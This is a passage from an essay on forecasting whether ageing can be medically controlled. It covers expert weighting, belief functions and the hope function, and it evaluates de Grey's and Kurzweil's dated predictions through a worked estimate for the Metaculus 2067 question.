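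Weights that fit old answers may not work on new ones. Abigail Colson and Cooke checked this in a 2017 paper, *Cross Validation for the Classical Model of Structured Expert Judgment*. For each of 33 studies, they set the weights using 80 percent of the calibration questions and tested them on the rest. Performance weights beat equal weights on a combined score in 26 studies, which would happen about one time in a thousand if the two methods were equally good. The advantage came from narrower ranges. On the held-out questions, the performance-weighted forecasts were about twice as informative as the equally weighted ones but somewhat less well calibrated.

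Veen, Stoel and colleagues (2017), in *Using the Data Agreement Criterion to Rank Experts' Beliefs*, propose a related measure and apply it to four directors at a financial company who forecast its average turnover per professional. It divides the misfit between each expert's forecast and the data by the misfit of a nearly flat forecast, which assumes almost nothing. A ratio above 1 means that the expert did worse than the nearly flat forecast. An expert who is slightly wrong but expresses uncertainty can do much better than one who is confidently wrong.

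Both methods need questions with known answers, and nobody knows what will happen in thirty years. A funder could instead use related questions that will be answered sooner. For example, the Interventions Testing Program of the US National Institute on Aging gives drugs to genetically varied mice at three laboratories, and gerontologists could forecast each result before it comes out. A specialist who does this well has shown that she understands mouse lifespans and the limits of her own knowledge. That is relevant to treatments, but she may still misjudge how long it takes to turn a mouse result into a therapy for people. The tournament on threats to humanity gives another reason for caution, because accuracy on its early questions was almost uncorrelated with forecasts for 2100. Performance weights should be trusted most on the parts of the problem that resemble the calibration questions,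 such as whether a drug that works in mice will pass its first human trial.

### Ranges instead of numbers

Some philosophers think that a person with weak evidence shouldn't have a single probability. The philosopher James Joyce defends *imprecise credences*, which represent a person's opinion as a set of probabilities, such as everything from 10 to 60 percent. He argues that an exact credence commits its holder to definite opinions that her evidence doesn't support. If she knows nothing about a coin's bias and spreads her credence evenly, she must give a 10 percent chance to the coin landing heads more than 90 percent of the time, though she has no evidence for that figure. Joyce compares an imprecise credence to a committee whose members each hold an exact probability and update it by Bayes' rule. If a result doubles every member's odds, a range of 10 to 60 percent becomes 18 to 75 percent.

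However, the range has to exclude some probabilities, because evidence can never narrow a range that includes every number between 0 and 100 percent. If evidence multiplies all possible odds by ten, the result is still all possible odds.

Elga argued against probability ranges in *Subjective Probabilities Should Be Sharp* (2010). In his example, adapted here to ageing, someone is offered two bets, one straight after the other.

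- The first loses $10 if medicine controls ageing by 2100 and wins $15 if it doesn't.
- The second wins $15 if medicine controls ageing by 2100 and loses $10 if it doesn't.

Taking both bets guarantees a profit of $5. The first is a good bet for anyone whose credence is below 60 percent and the second for anyone above 40 percent, so a person with an exact credence will accept at least one. Someone whose credence is a range from 10 to 80 percent may find neither clearly worth taking and refuse both, even though she knows about the guaranteed profit.

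A defender of ranges can say that the bettor should plan ahead and accept the second bet if she has refused the first. Elga objects that her choice would then depend on a bet she has already refused, which can't affect what the second one pays. His argument is strong for choices, since a funder has to accept or reject each grant and should do so consistently. It is weaker for reporting, because a forecaster can publish a range to show how weak her evidence is and still choose one number within it when she has to act.

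Lohn (2026) offers another way to show thin evidence in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, a brief for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). He imagines a die of which we have seen three sides, one with a star and two blank. The *Belief* in a star is 1/6, because only one side is known to have one. Its *Plausibility* is 4/6, because only two sides are known to be blank. Extrapolating from the three visible sides would give a probability of 1/3.

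Lohn records an expert's opinion as three numbers that add up to 1: certainty that the event will happen, certainty that it won't, and ignorance. The probability is the first number divided by the sum of the first two. Two gerontologists who both say 10 percent might therefore have very different opinions:

| | Control by 2100 | No control by 2100 | Ignorance |
|---|---|---|---|
| First gerontologist | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.90 |
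| Second gerontologist | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0 |

Suppose an independent mouse result gives 0.2 certainty of control and leaves the other 0.8 as ignorance. *Dempster's rule* multiplies the numbers for each pair of possibilities, drops the contradictory pairs and rescales the rest. This moves the first gerontologist's probability to 73 percent and the second's to 12 percent.

The answers depend heavily on how an analyst fills in the three numbers. In Lohn's own example, two independent experts are 15 and 20 percent certain of an AI catastrophe. If the remainder for each expert is ignorance, their combined Belief is 32 percent. If the remainder is certainty that no catastrophe will occur, Dempster's rule gives 4 percent. *Yager's rule*, which counts conflict between experts as ignorance, gives a Belief of 3 percent and a Plausibility of 32 percent in that case. Bayes' rule also gives 4 percent if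 both experts started at 50 percent, but it gives about 46 percent if they started at 5 percent and found separate evidence.

For experts who have read the same articles, Lohn recommends geometric pooling because it is externally Bayesian, which he takes to mean that the order of combining experts doesn't matter. Order independence is a different property, and geometric pooling lacks it. Pooling the specialists at 1 and 10 percent and then adding the one at 90, with equal weights each time, gives 35 percent. Pooling the specialists at 10 and 90 first and then adding the one at 1 gives 9 percent. A funder should therefore pool all three at once.

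Lohn concedes that the rules can give strange and varied results and that people have less practice stating Belief than probability. His main aim is clearer communication, and his simplest suggestion is to ask experts not only for a probability but also how strong the evidence is that the event will happen and how strong the evidence is that it won't. The answers would distinguish the two gerontologists, who both say 10 percent. But a foundation using the 2.5 percent threshold to decide on the grant would still need a single figure, because the threshold lies between the first gerontologist's Belief of 1 percent and her Plausibility of 91 percent.

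## Weighing dated predictions against missed dates and new results

A funder who has settled on one probability for ageing will soon have reason to reconsider it, because futurists will announce new dates, old dates will pass, and laboratories will publish results. She has to estimate a likelihood ratio for each of these events.

### What a confident forecast is worth

Kurzweil's forecast of escape velocity by about 2032 is weak evidence, because he also named dates fifteen years ahead in 2006 and 2013. Suppose there is a 95 percent chance that he would say "2032" if escape velocity really were that close, and an 85 percent chance if it weren't. The likelihood ratio is then 1.1, and a reader who began with the 5 percent that N = 100 gives for 2032 should move to 5.6 percent.

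Forecasts are even weaker evidence because of how they reach readers. Journalists look for people who predict a near date, and among thousands of scientists and investors they can always find one. Learning only that a famous person expects ageing to be defeated within a decade therefore tells a reader almost nothing, because some famous person would be predicting this in nearly any year.

Forecasters also speak differently to different audiences. The biologist Judith Campisi, who sat on the advisory board of de Grey's foundation, told MIT Technology Review that de Grey had "two hats", one for raising money and one for talking to scientists. Wearing the second, she said, he didn't really believe that anyone would live to 1,000. A reader quoted the interview in the comments on Fight Aging!'s *Reporting on the Longevity Leaders Conference*.

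That is one colleague's account, and de Grey has also been cautious in public. In a 2016 interview with a magazine for actuaries, which Fight Aging!'s *The Actuarial Press Interviews Aubrey de Grey* reproduces, he said nobody had "the faintest idea" how long the work would take. He saw at least a 10 percent chance that it would take more than another hundred years. This is better evidence of what he thinks than a bold date would be, because a fundraiser has little reason to say it unless he believes it.

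### The hope function

A deadline that passes without success is also evidence. Falk, Lipson and Konold (1994), in *The Ups and Downs of the Hope Function In a Fruitless Search*, calculated how much it should change a person's mind, using a lost letter as the example. An assistant puts letters in one of a desk's eight drawers 80 percent of the time and leaves them somewhere else the other 20 percent. You open the drawers one by one. After four empty drawers, the chance that the letter is in the desk has fallen from 80 percent to 67, and after seven it is 33 percent. Over the same search, the chance that it is in the next drawer rises from 10 percent to 17 and then to 33.

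Years can take the place of drawers. Let L be the prior chance that success comes within n years, with each year equally likely. If success is coming in that period, the chance of seeing none in the first i years is (n − i)/n. If it isn't, seeing none is certain. By Bayes' rule, the remaining chance is

[L(n − i)/n] / [L(n − i)/n + (1 − L)] = L(n − i)/(n − iL)

Dividing this by the n − i years that remain gives the chance for the next year alone, L/(n − iL).

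Suppose someone in 2004 gave an 80 percent chance that ageing would be controlled within 40 years, with that chance spread evenly over the period. Twenty-two years have now passed, and ageing is still not controlled.

0.8 × 18 / (40 − 22 × 0.8) = 14.4/22.4 = 0.64

Her long-run chance has fallen from 80 to 64 percent, while the chance for the next year has risen from 2 to 3.6 percent. Cut the Knot's *Diminishing Hopes* derives the same formula from odds. Twenty-two years without success are 40/18, or about 2.2, times as probable if success won't come within the period as if it will, so her odds fall from 4 to 1 to 1.8 to 1.

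A student in the study by Falk and colleagues found a simpler method, which is to represent the remaining 20 percent as extra, locked drawers. If each of the 40 years is a drawer with a 2 percent chance, the 20 percent becomes ten locked drawers. After 22 empty years, 28 drawers remain and 18 of them can be opened, so the long-run chance is 18/28 and the chance for the next year is 1/28.

None of the first 61 students tested gave the right numbers. Most of the wrong answers came from holding constant a probability that should have changed. Some students kept the desk at 80 percent however many drawers were empty. Others kept each drawer at 10 percent, so the desk's probability fell ten points with each empty drawer. For ageing, the first mistake leaves the chance of success by 2044 at 80 percent, and the second cuts it to 36 percent. A drawing of the desk with two locked drawers helped a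 third of a new group get the answer, but none of them could then solve the same problem about a late bus.

The formula also assumes that the chance is spread evenly over the years. In 2004 de Grey wrote that effective therapies for people were probably at least 25 years away. Someone who believed him would have put almost no probability on the years before 2029, so the years without a therapy since 2004 should hardly have lowered her 80 percent. Davidson's formula for past cases puts more of the probability early, and with N = 100 the chance for the next year falls from 1 percent in 2003 to 0.8 percent in 2027. An even spread, which makes the chance for the next year rise as years pass without success, suits a search through a limited list of options, while Davidson's formula suits a project of unknown difficulty.

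The choice affects whether a funder should keep paying. Benkert and Letina (2024), in *Never-ending Search for Innovation*, model a researcher who chooses among several projects, of which at most one can succeed. They prove that if the search is worth starting, it is worth continuing until it succeeds, which may never happen. A funder who sees ageing as that kind of search can become less hopeful overall and still have a better reason to fund research in 2027 than she had in 2005, whereas under Davidson's formula her reason gets weaker each year.

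### De Grey's dates

De Grey has given dates for more than twenty years.

| Year | Forecast | Date implied |
|---|---|---|
| 2004 | High probability of robust mouse rejuvenation within ten years, given about $100 million a year | 2014 |
| 2004 | Effective therapies for people probably at least 25 years away, possibly 100 | 2029 to 2104 |
| 2016 | Even chance of escape velocity in 20 to 25 years | 2036 to 2041 |
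| February 2019 | 18 years instead of 20 | 2037 |
| April 2019 | About a 50 percent chance by 2035 or so | 2035 |
| March 2024 | Even chance, within 12 to 15 years, of medicines that postpone ageing by about 20 years | 2036 to 2039 |

The last two come from interviews in Fight Aging!'s *Aubrey de Grey on the Dawn of the Era of Human Rejuvenation* and *Optimism on the Timeline for Extending Human Lifespans by 20 Years*. In *Extended life spans within reach*, a CNN article written as though in 2020, de Grey (2005) also described what he thought the money would buy. He imagined that the software billionaire Larry Ellison had paid $100 million a year for ten years, and that by 2015 mice treated from the age of two were living to five instead of three. In his scenario, human life expectancy had not moved and the record lifespan was still 122. He was right about the record, but Ellison did not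 provide the money and the five-year-old mice never appeared.

One reader complained in 2016 that de Grey had been saying "25 years" for at least a decade. Since then his predicted date has hardly slipped, because the wait he gave shrank by eight to ten years between 2016 and 2024, about as much time as had passed.

But a forecaster who keeps the same date as years pass is making a claim about progress. Suppose that in 2016 he had spread his 50 percent evenly over the 22 years to 2038. After eight years without success, the hope function would have lowered it to 39 percent. To justify saying 50 percent again in 2024, he would have needed evidence with a likelihood ratio of about 1.6. He probably put little probability on the early years, in which case weaker evidence would have been enough.

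He did report good news in February 2019, when he shortened his estimate because the kinds of damage seemed to affect one another more than he had thought, so repairing one would help with others. Two months later he said that his foundation had abandoned a SENS cancer programme because it hadn't worked well enough. He thought that cancer immunotherapy, developed by others, might make the programme unnecessary. A forecaster should have lowered her probability if she had counted only his original route to a cancer repair, but might have kept it if she had also counted the alternatives.

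### Forecasts that depend on money

De Grey's supporters say the money never came, so the mouse forecast didn't fail. In reply to the reader's complaint, the editor of Fight Aging! wrote that the 25-year figure for people had also always depended on funding of about $100 million a year. But in the 2004 paper, de Grey attached that condition only to the mouse forecast.

The defence is sound for the mouse forecast. His foundation received about $7 million in 2017, nearly all of it from four cryptocurrency donations that he called a one-off windfall. A conditional forecast should get no score when its condition fails, just as a bookmaker refunds bets on a race that is never run.

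Suppose that if de Grey's theory is right, the mouse milestone had a 90 percent chance of being reached by 2014 with the money and a 5 percent chance without it. If the theory is wrong, the chances were 5 percent and 1 percent. A miss with the money would have had a likelihood ratio of 0.10/0.95, which cuts the odds on his theory to about a tenth. The actual miss, without the money, has a ratio of 0.95/0.99, which hardly changes them.

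The defence has limits, though. The same reader pointed out that others had paid for much of what SENS needs, such as the gene editor CRISPR. Investors started Altos Labs, which works on rejuvenating cells, with $3 billion in 2022, according to National Geographic's *Are We on the Brink of Ending Aging?* (2026). That is three times the total de Grey had asked for, although it went to a different approach. Since 2022, his supporters can claim a lack of funding only for his plan, not for the whole field.

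The refusals are also weak evidence that the plan won't work. If funders would back 30 percent of plans that were going to work and 10 percent of plans that weren't, their refusal has a likelihood ratio of 0.7/0.9, or 0.78.

A forecast that depends on funding can be scored only if the forecaster states the amount, the recipient and the deadline beforehand. De Grey asked for "adequate and focused" funding, so if $100 million a year had arrived and the mice had still died at the usual age, he could have said that the money wasn't focused. It also helps to give a probability that the funding will arrive. Someone who gives the milestone a 90 percent chance with the money and a 5 percent chance without it, and gives the money a 10 percent chance of arriving, is committed to an overall forecast of 13.5 percent, which can be scored whether or not the money arrives.

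### Kurzweil's dates

Kurzweil attached no such condition. In 2006 he wrote in Scientific American's *Reprogramming Biology* that within 15 years medicine would be adding more than a year annually to remaining life expectancy. That had not happened by 2021. *The near-term inevitability of radical life extension and expansion* (Kurzweil, 2006) put radical life extension "only a couple of decades away", which means about now. In Fight Aging!'s *A Look at Some of Ray Kurzweil's Predictions on Longevity* (2013), he again expected escape velocity in 15 years, or about 2028. By 2024 he expected people who are diligent about their health to reach it between 2029 and 2035, according to Next Big Idea Club's *What Merging with AI Could Mean for Humanity*.

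Between 2006 and 2013, his predicted date moved seven years later. In the thirteen years since, it has moved only about four years, so the prediction is now much closer to being tested. But the word "diligent" makes it harder to test, because nobody publishes life tables for diligent people.

A reader in 2006 gave 80 percent to a forecast that a result would arrive within fifteen years. By 2021 it hadn't arrived, which left only the possibility she had given 20 percent, that the forecast was wrong. If she now adopts a forecast of 2032, she is giving probability to years her original estimate left out, and she needs a reason for this that she didn't have in 2006.

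One of Ray Kurzweil's claims can be checked now. He said in Time's 2024 article *Ray Kurzweil* that research gives people back about four months for each year they age. The longest-lived populations have gained only about two and a half months a year since 1990.

### What the mice showed

De Grey's LEV (longevity escape velocity) Foundation finished its 1,000-mouse study of combined treatments in February 2025. From the age of about 19 months, different groups of mice received a drug meant to kill senescent cells, a gene therapy that lengthens telomeres, stem cells from young donors, rapamycin, or combinations of these. The foundation had lowered its target. De Grey now defines robust mouse rejuvenation as adding 12 months to both average and maximum lifespan, which doubles the remaining life of mice that usually live for 30 months. In 2004 he forecast a trebling of remaining life, which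 would add about twice as much.

In May 2024 LEV Foundation (2024) compared how long treated and untreated mice had taken, from the start of the study, to fall to the same level of survival. Treated females had taken 1.66 times as long and treated males 1.50 times, against a target of 2. De Grey thought this result was a good deal better than any other he knew of. A year later, with every mouse dead, LEV Foundation (2025) reported about as much life extension as calorie restriction had been achieving for decades. The 2024 comparison was made when around half the mice were still alive, so it couldn't show that the oldest would gain little.

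Both sides can explain these results without giving up their theories. Among males, all four treatments together did better than rapamycin alone for most of the study. Among females, rapamycin alone did nearly as well as all four. Females that received the other three treatments without rapamycin kept pace with the best groups for about a year, and then their survival dropped to that of untreated mice. De Grey infers that the repairs worked but wore off, since the mice got some of them only once. A sceptic can say that the three repairs had no lasting effect.

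The foundation's second study would help decide between these explanations. De Grey plans to give eight treatments to 2,000 mice and to repeat some of the repairs. He hoped to start in the second half of 2025 if he could raise the money, about $5 million by his estimate. According to Live Forever Club's *Rejuvenating Aging*, the foundation then aimed to start the main study in 2026 and expected the key results around 2028. If he published a probability for the 12-month target before the study began, a funder could test that conditional forecast for a twentieth of one year's budget in the 2004 plan.

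Even a complete success in mice should change people's probabilities less than de Grey hopes. By October 2022 researchers had reported 212 ways of lengthening life in mice or rats, and regulators have approved none of them for slowing ageing in people. The optimist and sceptic who earlier treated the mouse milestone as a crux gave answers implying likelihood ratios of 2.7 and 3.5 for it. A gain of a few months must be much weaker evidence.

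De Grey also expects the milestone to help partly by persuading people. In *The Mouse That Could Change Everything*, he says that a mouse living a year longer than it should would change humanity's relationship with ageing. The foundation doesn't plan to take the mouse therapy straight into people, but hopes that proof in mice will bring in money for human research. A forecaster can therefore raise her estimate a little when the mice live longer, and then by more if the money follows.

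### What the human trials show

In April 2026 a man in his early seventies with advanced glaucoma became the first person to receive an injection of ER-100, a treatment carrying instructions for three proteins that switch genes on and off. The proteins are meant to return damaged nerve cells to a younger state without turning them into a different kind of cell, a method called *partial reprogramming*. Life Biosciences, which David Sinclair co-founded, is running the trial.

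National Geographic reports that the first phase will cover 12 patients, may last five years and is meant only to show that the injection is safe. Sinclair chose the eye because it is enclosed and has its own immune defences, which makes the trial safer but also means that success would show less about treating a whole body. The mouse evidence has a similar limit. Scientific American reports that switching reprogramming genes on and off lengthened the lives of mice with a disease that causes accelerated ageing, while in normal old mice it improved the healing of muscle and pancreas.

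Another 2026 result concerns rentosertib, a drug for a scarring disease of the lungs that the company Insilico Medicine found with the help of AI. Six clocks that estimate biological age from proteins gave younger readings in patients who took it. But Garth (2026) points out in *Rentosertib puts aging clocks to the clinical test* that it is hard to separate slower ageing from the effect of treating the disease. A drug that heals sick lungs might make a patient's proteins look younger without slowing ageing.

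A drug can improve a test result without improving health. *The Best of 2026, the deep dive* (Griffin, 2026) describes a drug that cut a particle linked to heart disease by about 78 percent without reducing heart attacks. Kurzweil's 2006 essay cited Pfizer's drug torcetrapib, which raised "good" cholesterol and seemed to halt the hardening of arteries in mid-stage trials. Pfizer abandoned it that December because more patients were dying on the drug than without it.

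Here are illustrative probabilities for such results on the optimist's view, that medicine can repair ageing within decades, and on the sceptic's.

| Result | Optimist's view | Sceptic's view | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four treatments in mice add no more life than calorie restriction | 60% | 80% | 0.75 |
| A first trial of partial reprogramming begins in people | 90% | 80% | 1.1 |
| Ageing clocks read younger in a lung-disease trial | 70% | 60% | 1.2 |
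| A drug fixes a heart-risk marker but not heart attacks | 50% | 60% | 0.8 |

The ratios multiply to about 0.8, so someone who began undecided would now be 45 percent confident in the optimist's view. To justify a much larger change in either direction, they would have to argue that one view made a result several times more probable than the other did. That would be reasonable if ER-100 restored lost sight in most of the 12 patients, but the start of the trial shows mainly that investors would pay for it and regulators would allow it.

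### Whether AI shortens the wait

Kurzweil's case for 2032 depends on AI. Gefen reports that Kurzweil expects AI systems to scan millions of possible drugs, find targets for them and simulate biology far faster than laboratories can work. Amodei's prediction about biology rests on the same idea, so the two count largely as one argument.

Kurzweil made much the same argument in 2006 about DNA sequencing, whose cost was halving every year. The cost of sequencing a human genome did fall from about $10 million then to under $1,000 by 2021, which is close to his yearly halving. In the same fifteen years, life expectancy in the longest-lived countries rose no faster than before. Cheap sequencing gave biologists more data, but they still had to work out which treatments to try and then test them. AI may be different because it can also help choose the treatments.

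Testing therapies on people is harder to speed up than discovering them. Suppose a therapy takes five years to discover, two to test in animals and eight to take through human trials. If AI made discovery ten times faster, the total would fall from 15 years to 10.5. A reader of Fight Aging! argued in 2019 that even an AI that designed a cure in weeks would have to wait for the trials.

For ageing the wait may be longer still. Fight Aging! expects it to take at least ten to twenty years from first use to learn how a new combination of therapies affects human lifespan. That could take up the whole interval de Grey's argument allows between one generation of treatments and the next, in which case doctors would have to adopt new treatments before anyone had confirmed that the previous ones lengthened life.

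AI could help with trials partly by supplying more and better candidate treatments. If each has a 5 percent chance of working in people, and they succeed or fail independently, twenty of them have a 64 percent chance of producing at least one success. If they all rely on the same idea about ageing, and would succeed or fail together, the chance stays close to 5 percent.

The second way is to find early signs that a treatment is working. *Scientists find ways to extend mice's lives* (Afshar, 2026) describes a study in which researchers gave male mice one of four life-extending drugs or 40 percent less food. After eight months they measured small molecules in seven tissues. A machine-learning program could tell treated mice from untreated ones before any difference in survival appeared. If the same signs worked in people, a trial could take months instead of decades. But researchers would first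 have to show that the signs predict longer lives, and for that they need people whose lifespans they already know. Stored blood samples from old studies might provide some of that evidence without another long wait.

Davidson's formula, with trials counted by research effort, gives a rough idea of how much the chance of controlling ageing could rise if research sped up. If AI makes total research on ageing grow by 30 percent a year for ten years, after which growth returns to normal, those ten years count as 62 ordinary ones. The chance of control by 2067 then rises from 25 to 43 percent for N = 100, and from 4 to 8 percent for N = 1,000. Both gains are too large if human trials can't keep up with laboratory research.

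The claim that AI will speed up ageing research therefore depends partly on regulators and trial design, and a forecaster can check that part well before 2067. For example, they can ask whether the US Food and Drug Administration will approve any drug by 2035 based on a marker of ageing, without evidence that the drug prevents a particular disease. Such an approval would remove much of the delay that AI can't remove in the laboratory.

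## One ageing question worked through in full

The Metaculus question *25 year lifespan increase discovery by 2067* asks whether, by 1 January 2067, "any medical interventions for healthy adults" will "extend average lifespans by at least 25 years". It gives a date and a threshold, but a forecaster still has to decide what would count as a yes.

Open Philanthropy's *Mechanisms of Aging* (2017) includes a forecast with the same date and threshold but fuller terms. The program officer Nick Beckstead gave at least a 93 percent probability that, by that date, no set of treatments will have been shown, "according to conventional wisdom in the medical community", to add 25 years to the average lifespan of adults "healthy apart from normal aging". The gain is measured against people who don't take the treatments, and diet, exercise and treatments that already existed don't count. The forecast doesn't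 apply if something like transformative AI speeds up science to a historically exceptional degree, an exception that Metaculus' headline question lacks.

If life expectancy keeps rising by the 2.5 years a decade that Vaupel expected in *In Methuselah's Mould*, that trend alone will supply ten of the 25 years when the gain is measured against today's lifespans. Under Beckstead's terms the trend contributes nothing, because it raises life expectancy in both groups. The estimate below uses his terms but drops the AI exemption.

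### How anyone could know by 2067

The main difficulty with the wording is that people who gain 25 years will take a long time to die. Suppose, as de Grey does, that healthy 60-year-olds have a 1 percent chance of dying within a year and that this risk rises 10 percent with each year of age. They would live to about 81 on average, so treated people would have to live to about 106. To measure that gain from completed lives, researchers would have had to start treatment by about 2020.

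Researchers can get an answer sooner by comparing death rates. To add 25 years for these people, a treatment would have to cut their risk of dying at every later age to about a fourteenth of normal. In a ten-year trial with 1,000 people in each group, about 150 untreated people would die, against about 11 treated ones. The difference would be obvious, but to conclude that the treatment adds 25 years, doctors would have to assume that the protection lasts. If treated people's risk returned to normal for their age when the trial ended, the treatment would have added only about two and a half years.

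Question writers have handled this in different ways. Beckstead leaves it to medical opinion. Manifold, a site where people bet play money on forecasts, has a question about a 20-year gain from AI, *By which year will AI significantly extend the human lifespan*. Its author thinks waiting twenty years for confirmation is impractical and would accept expected gains in a test group. Another Manifold question, *Will All Diseases and Aging be Effectively Cured by 2050?*, resolves yes if the annual American death rate stays at or below 0.05 percent for a year in every age group from 30 to 84. Anyone can check that, but the target is far harder, since an 80-year-old's risk of death would have to fall more than a hundredfold. Bettors gave it a 13 percent chance.

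If medical opinion settles the question, a ten-year trial and a year or two of argument must finish before 2067, so a treatment has to be in a large human trial by about 2055.

### What other people have said

The Metaculus community forecast was 52.2 percent in December 2024. It was 58 percent, from 104 forecasters, in a copy of the question from October 2025, and 53.2 percent, from 107 forecasters, in June 2026. In June 2025, the middle half of forecasters ranged from 33 to 78 percent.

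Beckstead's forecast gives a yes at most a 7 percent chance. Two biochemists with no background in ageing research had spent about six weeks surveying the field for Open Philanthropy. They identified four promising goals: restoring youthful chemical marks on DNA, dealing with senescent cells, reviving stem cells, and growing replacement tissue. Even if scientists achieved one or two of these, the team expected average lifespan to stay within the range that some people already reach. It thought that anything more radical would probably need further successes, including some not on the list, and that much of the work had to wait for better tools, such as ways to deliver a drug only to chosen cells. According to the report, the team already held this view and the survey hardly changed it, so the 7 percent is mostly a prior.

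The two figures look incompatible, but much of the gap may come from the AI exemption. Suppose Beckstead's 7 percent is right for a world without an exceptional speed-up, and that such a speed-up has an 80 percent chance. Then Metaculus' 53 percent requires

(0.53 − 0.2 × 0.07) / 0.8 = 0.645

or a 64.5 percent chance of success if the speed-up comes. Both figures can be right as long as the chance of a speed-up is at least about 50 percent. Forecasters on the site do seem to be counting on AI. Metaculus' *Five years after AGI, will there be widely available radical life extension* (2024) stood at 53 percent in June 2026, almost the same as the 2067 question. That number is unstable, though. It was 35 percent in January 2025, with 49 forecasters, and 65 percent in October, with 88.

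Scientists rarely give a probability, and their remarks are easy to misread. In 2004 de Grey wrote that David Sinclair and two other prominent biologists thought only a "modest (say, 30%)" increase in lifespan was achievable. Thirty percent of an 83-year life is 25 years, which matches what the 2067 question asks. But the 30 percent was probably de Grey's own figure, since *In Methuselah's Mould* quotes Sinclair as saying it would be great to give people "an extra five years". A forecaster shouldn't count it as expert support.

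### A starting range from past cases

Consider a forecaster who begins near the middle of the debate. All her inputs are illustrative, and another careful person could choose differently.

She again counts years of research from 2002, so there are 24 failed years by the end of 2026 and 29 more years until 2055. Values of N from 1,000 down to 100 give probabilities of 3 to 19 percent. She picks N = 300, near the geometric mean of 100 and 1,000, and gets 8 percent, close to Beckstead's ceiling for a world without a speed-up.

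If AI makes research on ageing grow by 30 percent a year for ten years, those 29 years count as 81, and her figure rises to 20 percent. She gives this an even chance, since faster drug discovery may not shorten the trials.

0.5 × 0.08 + 0.5 × 0.20 = 0.14

This figure already accounts for the 24 years without success, so she must not lower it again because nobody has controlled ageing yet or because Kurzweil's date of 2021 has passed. If she applied a likelihood ratio of 0.5 for "it hasn't happened so far", she would count the same evidence twice and cut her final estimate roughly in half.

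### An estimate from the parts

She then lists what has to happen, giving each step a probability that assumes the earlier ones have succeeded.

- Doctors can deliver treatments to most cells in most organs: 60 percent. Gene therapies reach some organs now, but none reaches most of the body's cells. There are almost three decades left, and many laboratories want this for other diseases.
- Biologists find a set of repairs that cuts death rates more than tenfold in animals: 35 percent. De Grey's four treatments added only about four months to the lives of mice, and his list of damage may be incomplete.
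- The repairs work about as well in people and are in a large trial by 2055: 40 percent. Treatments that lengthen rodents' lives have a poor record in people, but none of them came close to a tenfold cut in death rates.
- Doctors accept the result by the end of 2066: 85 percent. A difference between 150 deaths and 11 would be hard to dispute, though some doctors might doubt that the protection lasts.

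Multiplying the four probabilities gives 7 percent. She is 60 percent sure this is the right way to break up the problem. If it isn't, she uses the 14 percent from past cases.

0.6 × 0.07 + 0.4 × 0.14 = 0.10

### Adding other people's figures

The Metaculus figure deserves some weight, but much less than 107 independent opinions would. Forecasters on the site can see the community's number and have mostly read the same articles, including interviews with de Grey, and their forecasts won't be scored for forty years.

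A forecast from a larger crowd on the same site is another reason to lower the estimate. Metaculus' *Will someone born before 2001 live to be 150?* has about 1,600 forecasters and stood at 28 percent in June 2026. Adding 25 years to Calment's record of 122 gives 147, and people born in 2000 would not turn 150 until 2150, after another 83 years of medical progress. So if treatments do add 25 years by 2067, the chance that someone from that generation reaches 150 is perhaps 75 percent. The chance of the 25-year gain can then be at most 37 percent (0.28/0.75).

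She uses 37 percent for the crowd and gives it a quarter of the weight, treating the crowd as one well-informed person and her own estimate as if it drew on three. She pools the two with the weighted geometric mean of odds, because both sides have seen much the same evidence. Her 10 percent converts to odds of 0.11, and the crowd's 37 percent to odds of 0.59.

0.11^0.75 × 0.59^0.25 = 0.17

That is 14 percent. She leaves out Beckstead's 7 percent because it is conditional and because she has already compared it with the matching part of her own estimate. She also ignores the Manifold question about AI and a 20-year gain. Its six answers, from "before 2030" to "never", add up to 230 percent.

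### Recent results

She can now apply likelihood ratios, but only for evidence she hasn't already used. She used De Grey's mouse study to set her 35 percent for the repairs, so she can't count it again.

In September 2026, *GLP-1 Weight-Loss Drugs Can Slow Aging and Extend Life Span* (Sagar, 2026) reported that old female mice lived about 12 percent longer on semaglutide, the active ingredient in Ozempic. The next month, *Blocking One Enzyme Extended Lifespan in Aging Mice by 17%* (Nield, 2026) reported a 17 percent gain. Even if people gained the same percentages, an 83-year life would grow by only about 10 or 14 years. Both an optimist and a sceptic would expect a steady supply of such results, so she gives the two results together a ratio of 1.05.

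She gives another ratio of 1.05 to the early chemical signs of longer life that Afshar described, which could help a trial finish before 2067. She gives claims about life-extending peptides (short chains of amino acids) a ratio of 1 because they remain inconclusive until long-term mortality data arrive, according to *Life-extending peptides are likely not around the corner* (Fattorini, 2026).

Together the ratios multiply to 1.1, which moves her from 14 to 16 percent.

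### The same steps for a sceptic and an optimist

The sceptic agrees with Estep and colleagues that delivering genes throughout the body is very hard, and thinks mouse results seldom carry over to people. He doubts that AI can speed up experiments on living animals, so he treats Beckstead's 7 percent as an answer to the whole question. The optimist expects AI to supply better treatments and better ways to deliver them. She points out that researchers have several approaches to each kind of damage, and uses the Metaculus figure without adjusting it. Both use the same weights as the middle forecaster.

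| Illustrative input or result | Sceptic | Middle | Optimist |
|---|---|---|---|
| N | 1,000 | 300 | 100 |
| AI speeds up ageing research | 20% | 50% | 90% |
| **Estimate from past cases** | 4% | 14% | 38% |
| Delivery to most cells | 40% | 60% | 90% |
| Repairs work in animals | 15% | 35% | 70% |
| Repairs work in people, in a trial by 2055 | 25% | 40% | 80% |
| Doctors accept the result in time | 70% | 85% | 95% |
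| **All four parts** | 1% | 7% | 48% |
| **Parts and past cases combined** | 2% | 10% | 44% |
| Other people's figure | 7% | 37% | 53% |
| Likelihood ratio for recent results | 1.0 | 1.1 | 1.2 |
| **Final credence** | 3% | 16% | 51% |

We can find out which inputs matter most by starting from the middle forecaster's 16 percent and replacing one input at a time with the sceptic's or the optimist's value.

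| Input replaced | Sceptic's value | Optimist's value |
|---|---|---|
| The four parts | 11% | 37% |
| N | 11% | 22% |
| Other people's figure | 10% | 18% |
| AI speeds up ageing research | 14% | 18% |
| Recent results | 14% | 17% |

The four parts account for most of the gap between the optimist and the sceptic. The two forecasters differ most on whether biologists can find repairs that cut death rates enough in animals, which the optimist thinks is nearly five times as likely as the sceptic does. Recent results matter least, although they get most of the press coverage. The table understates the effect of AI, because each forecaster's probabilities for the parts also depend on how much help they expect from it.

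Without the allowance for being wrong, and before consulting anyone else, the sceptic and the optimist would have been at 1 and 48 percent.

### Results due by about 2035

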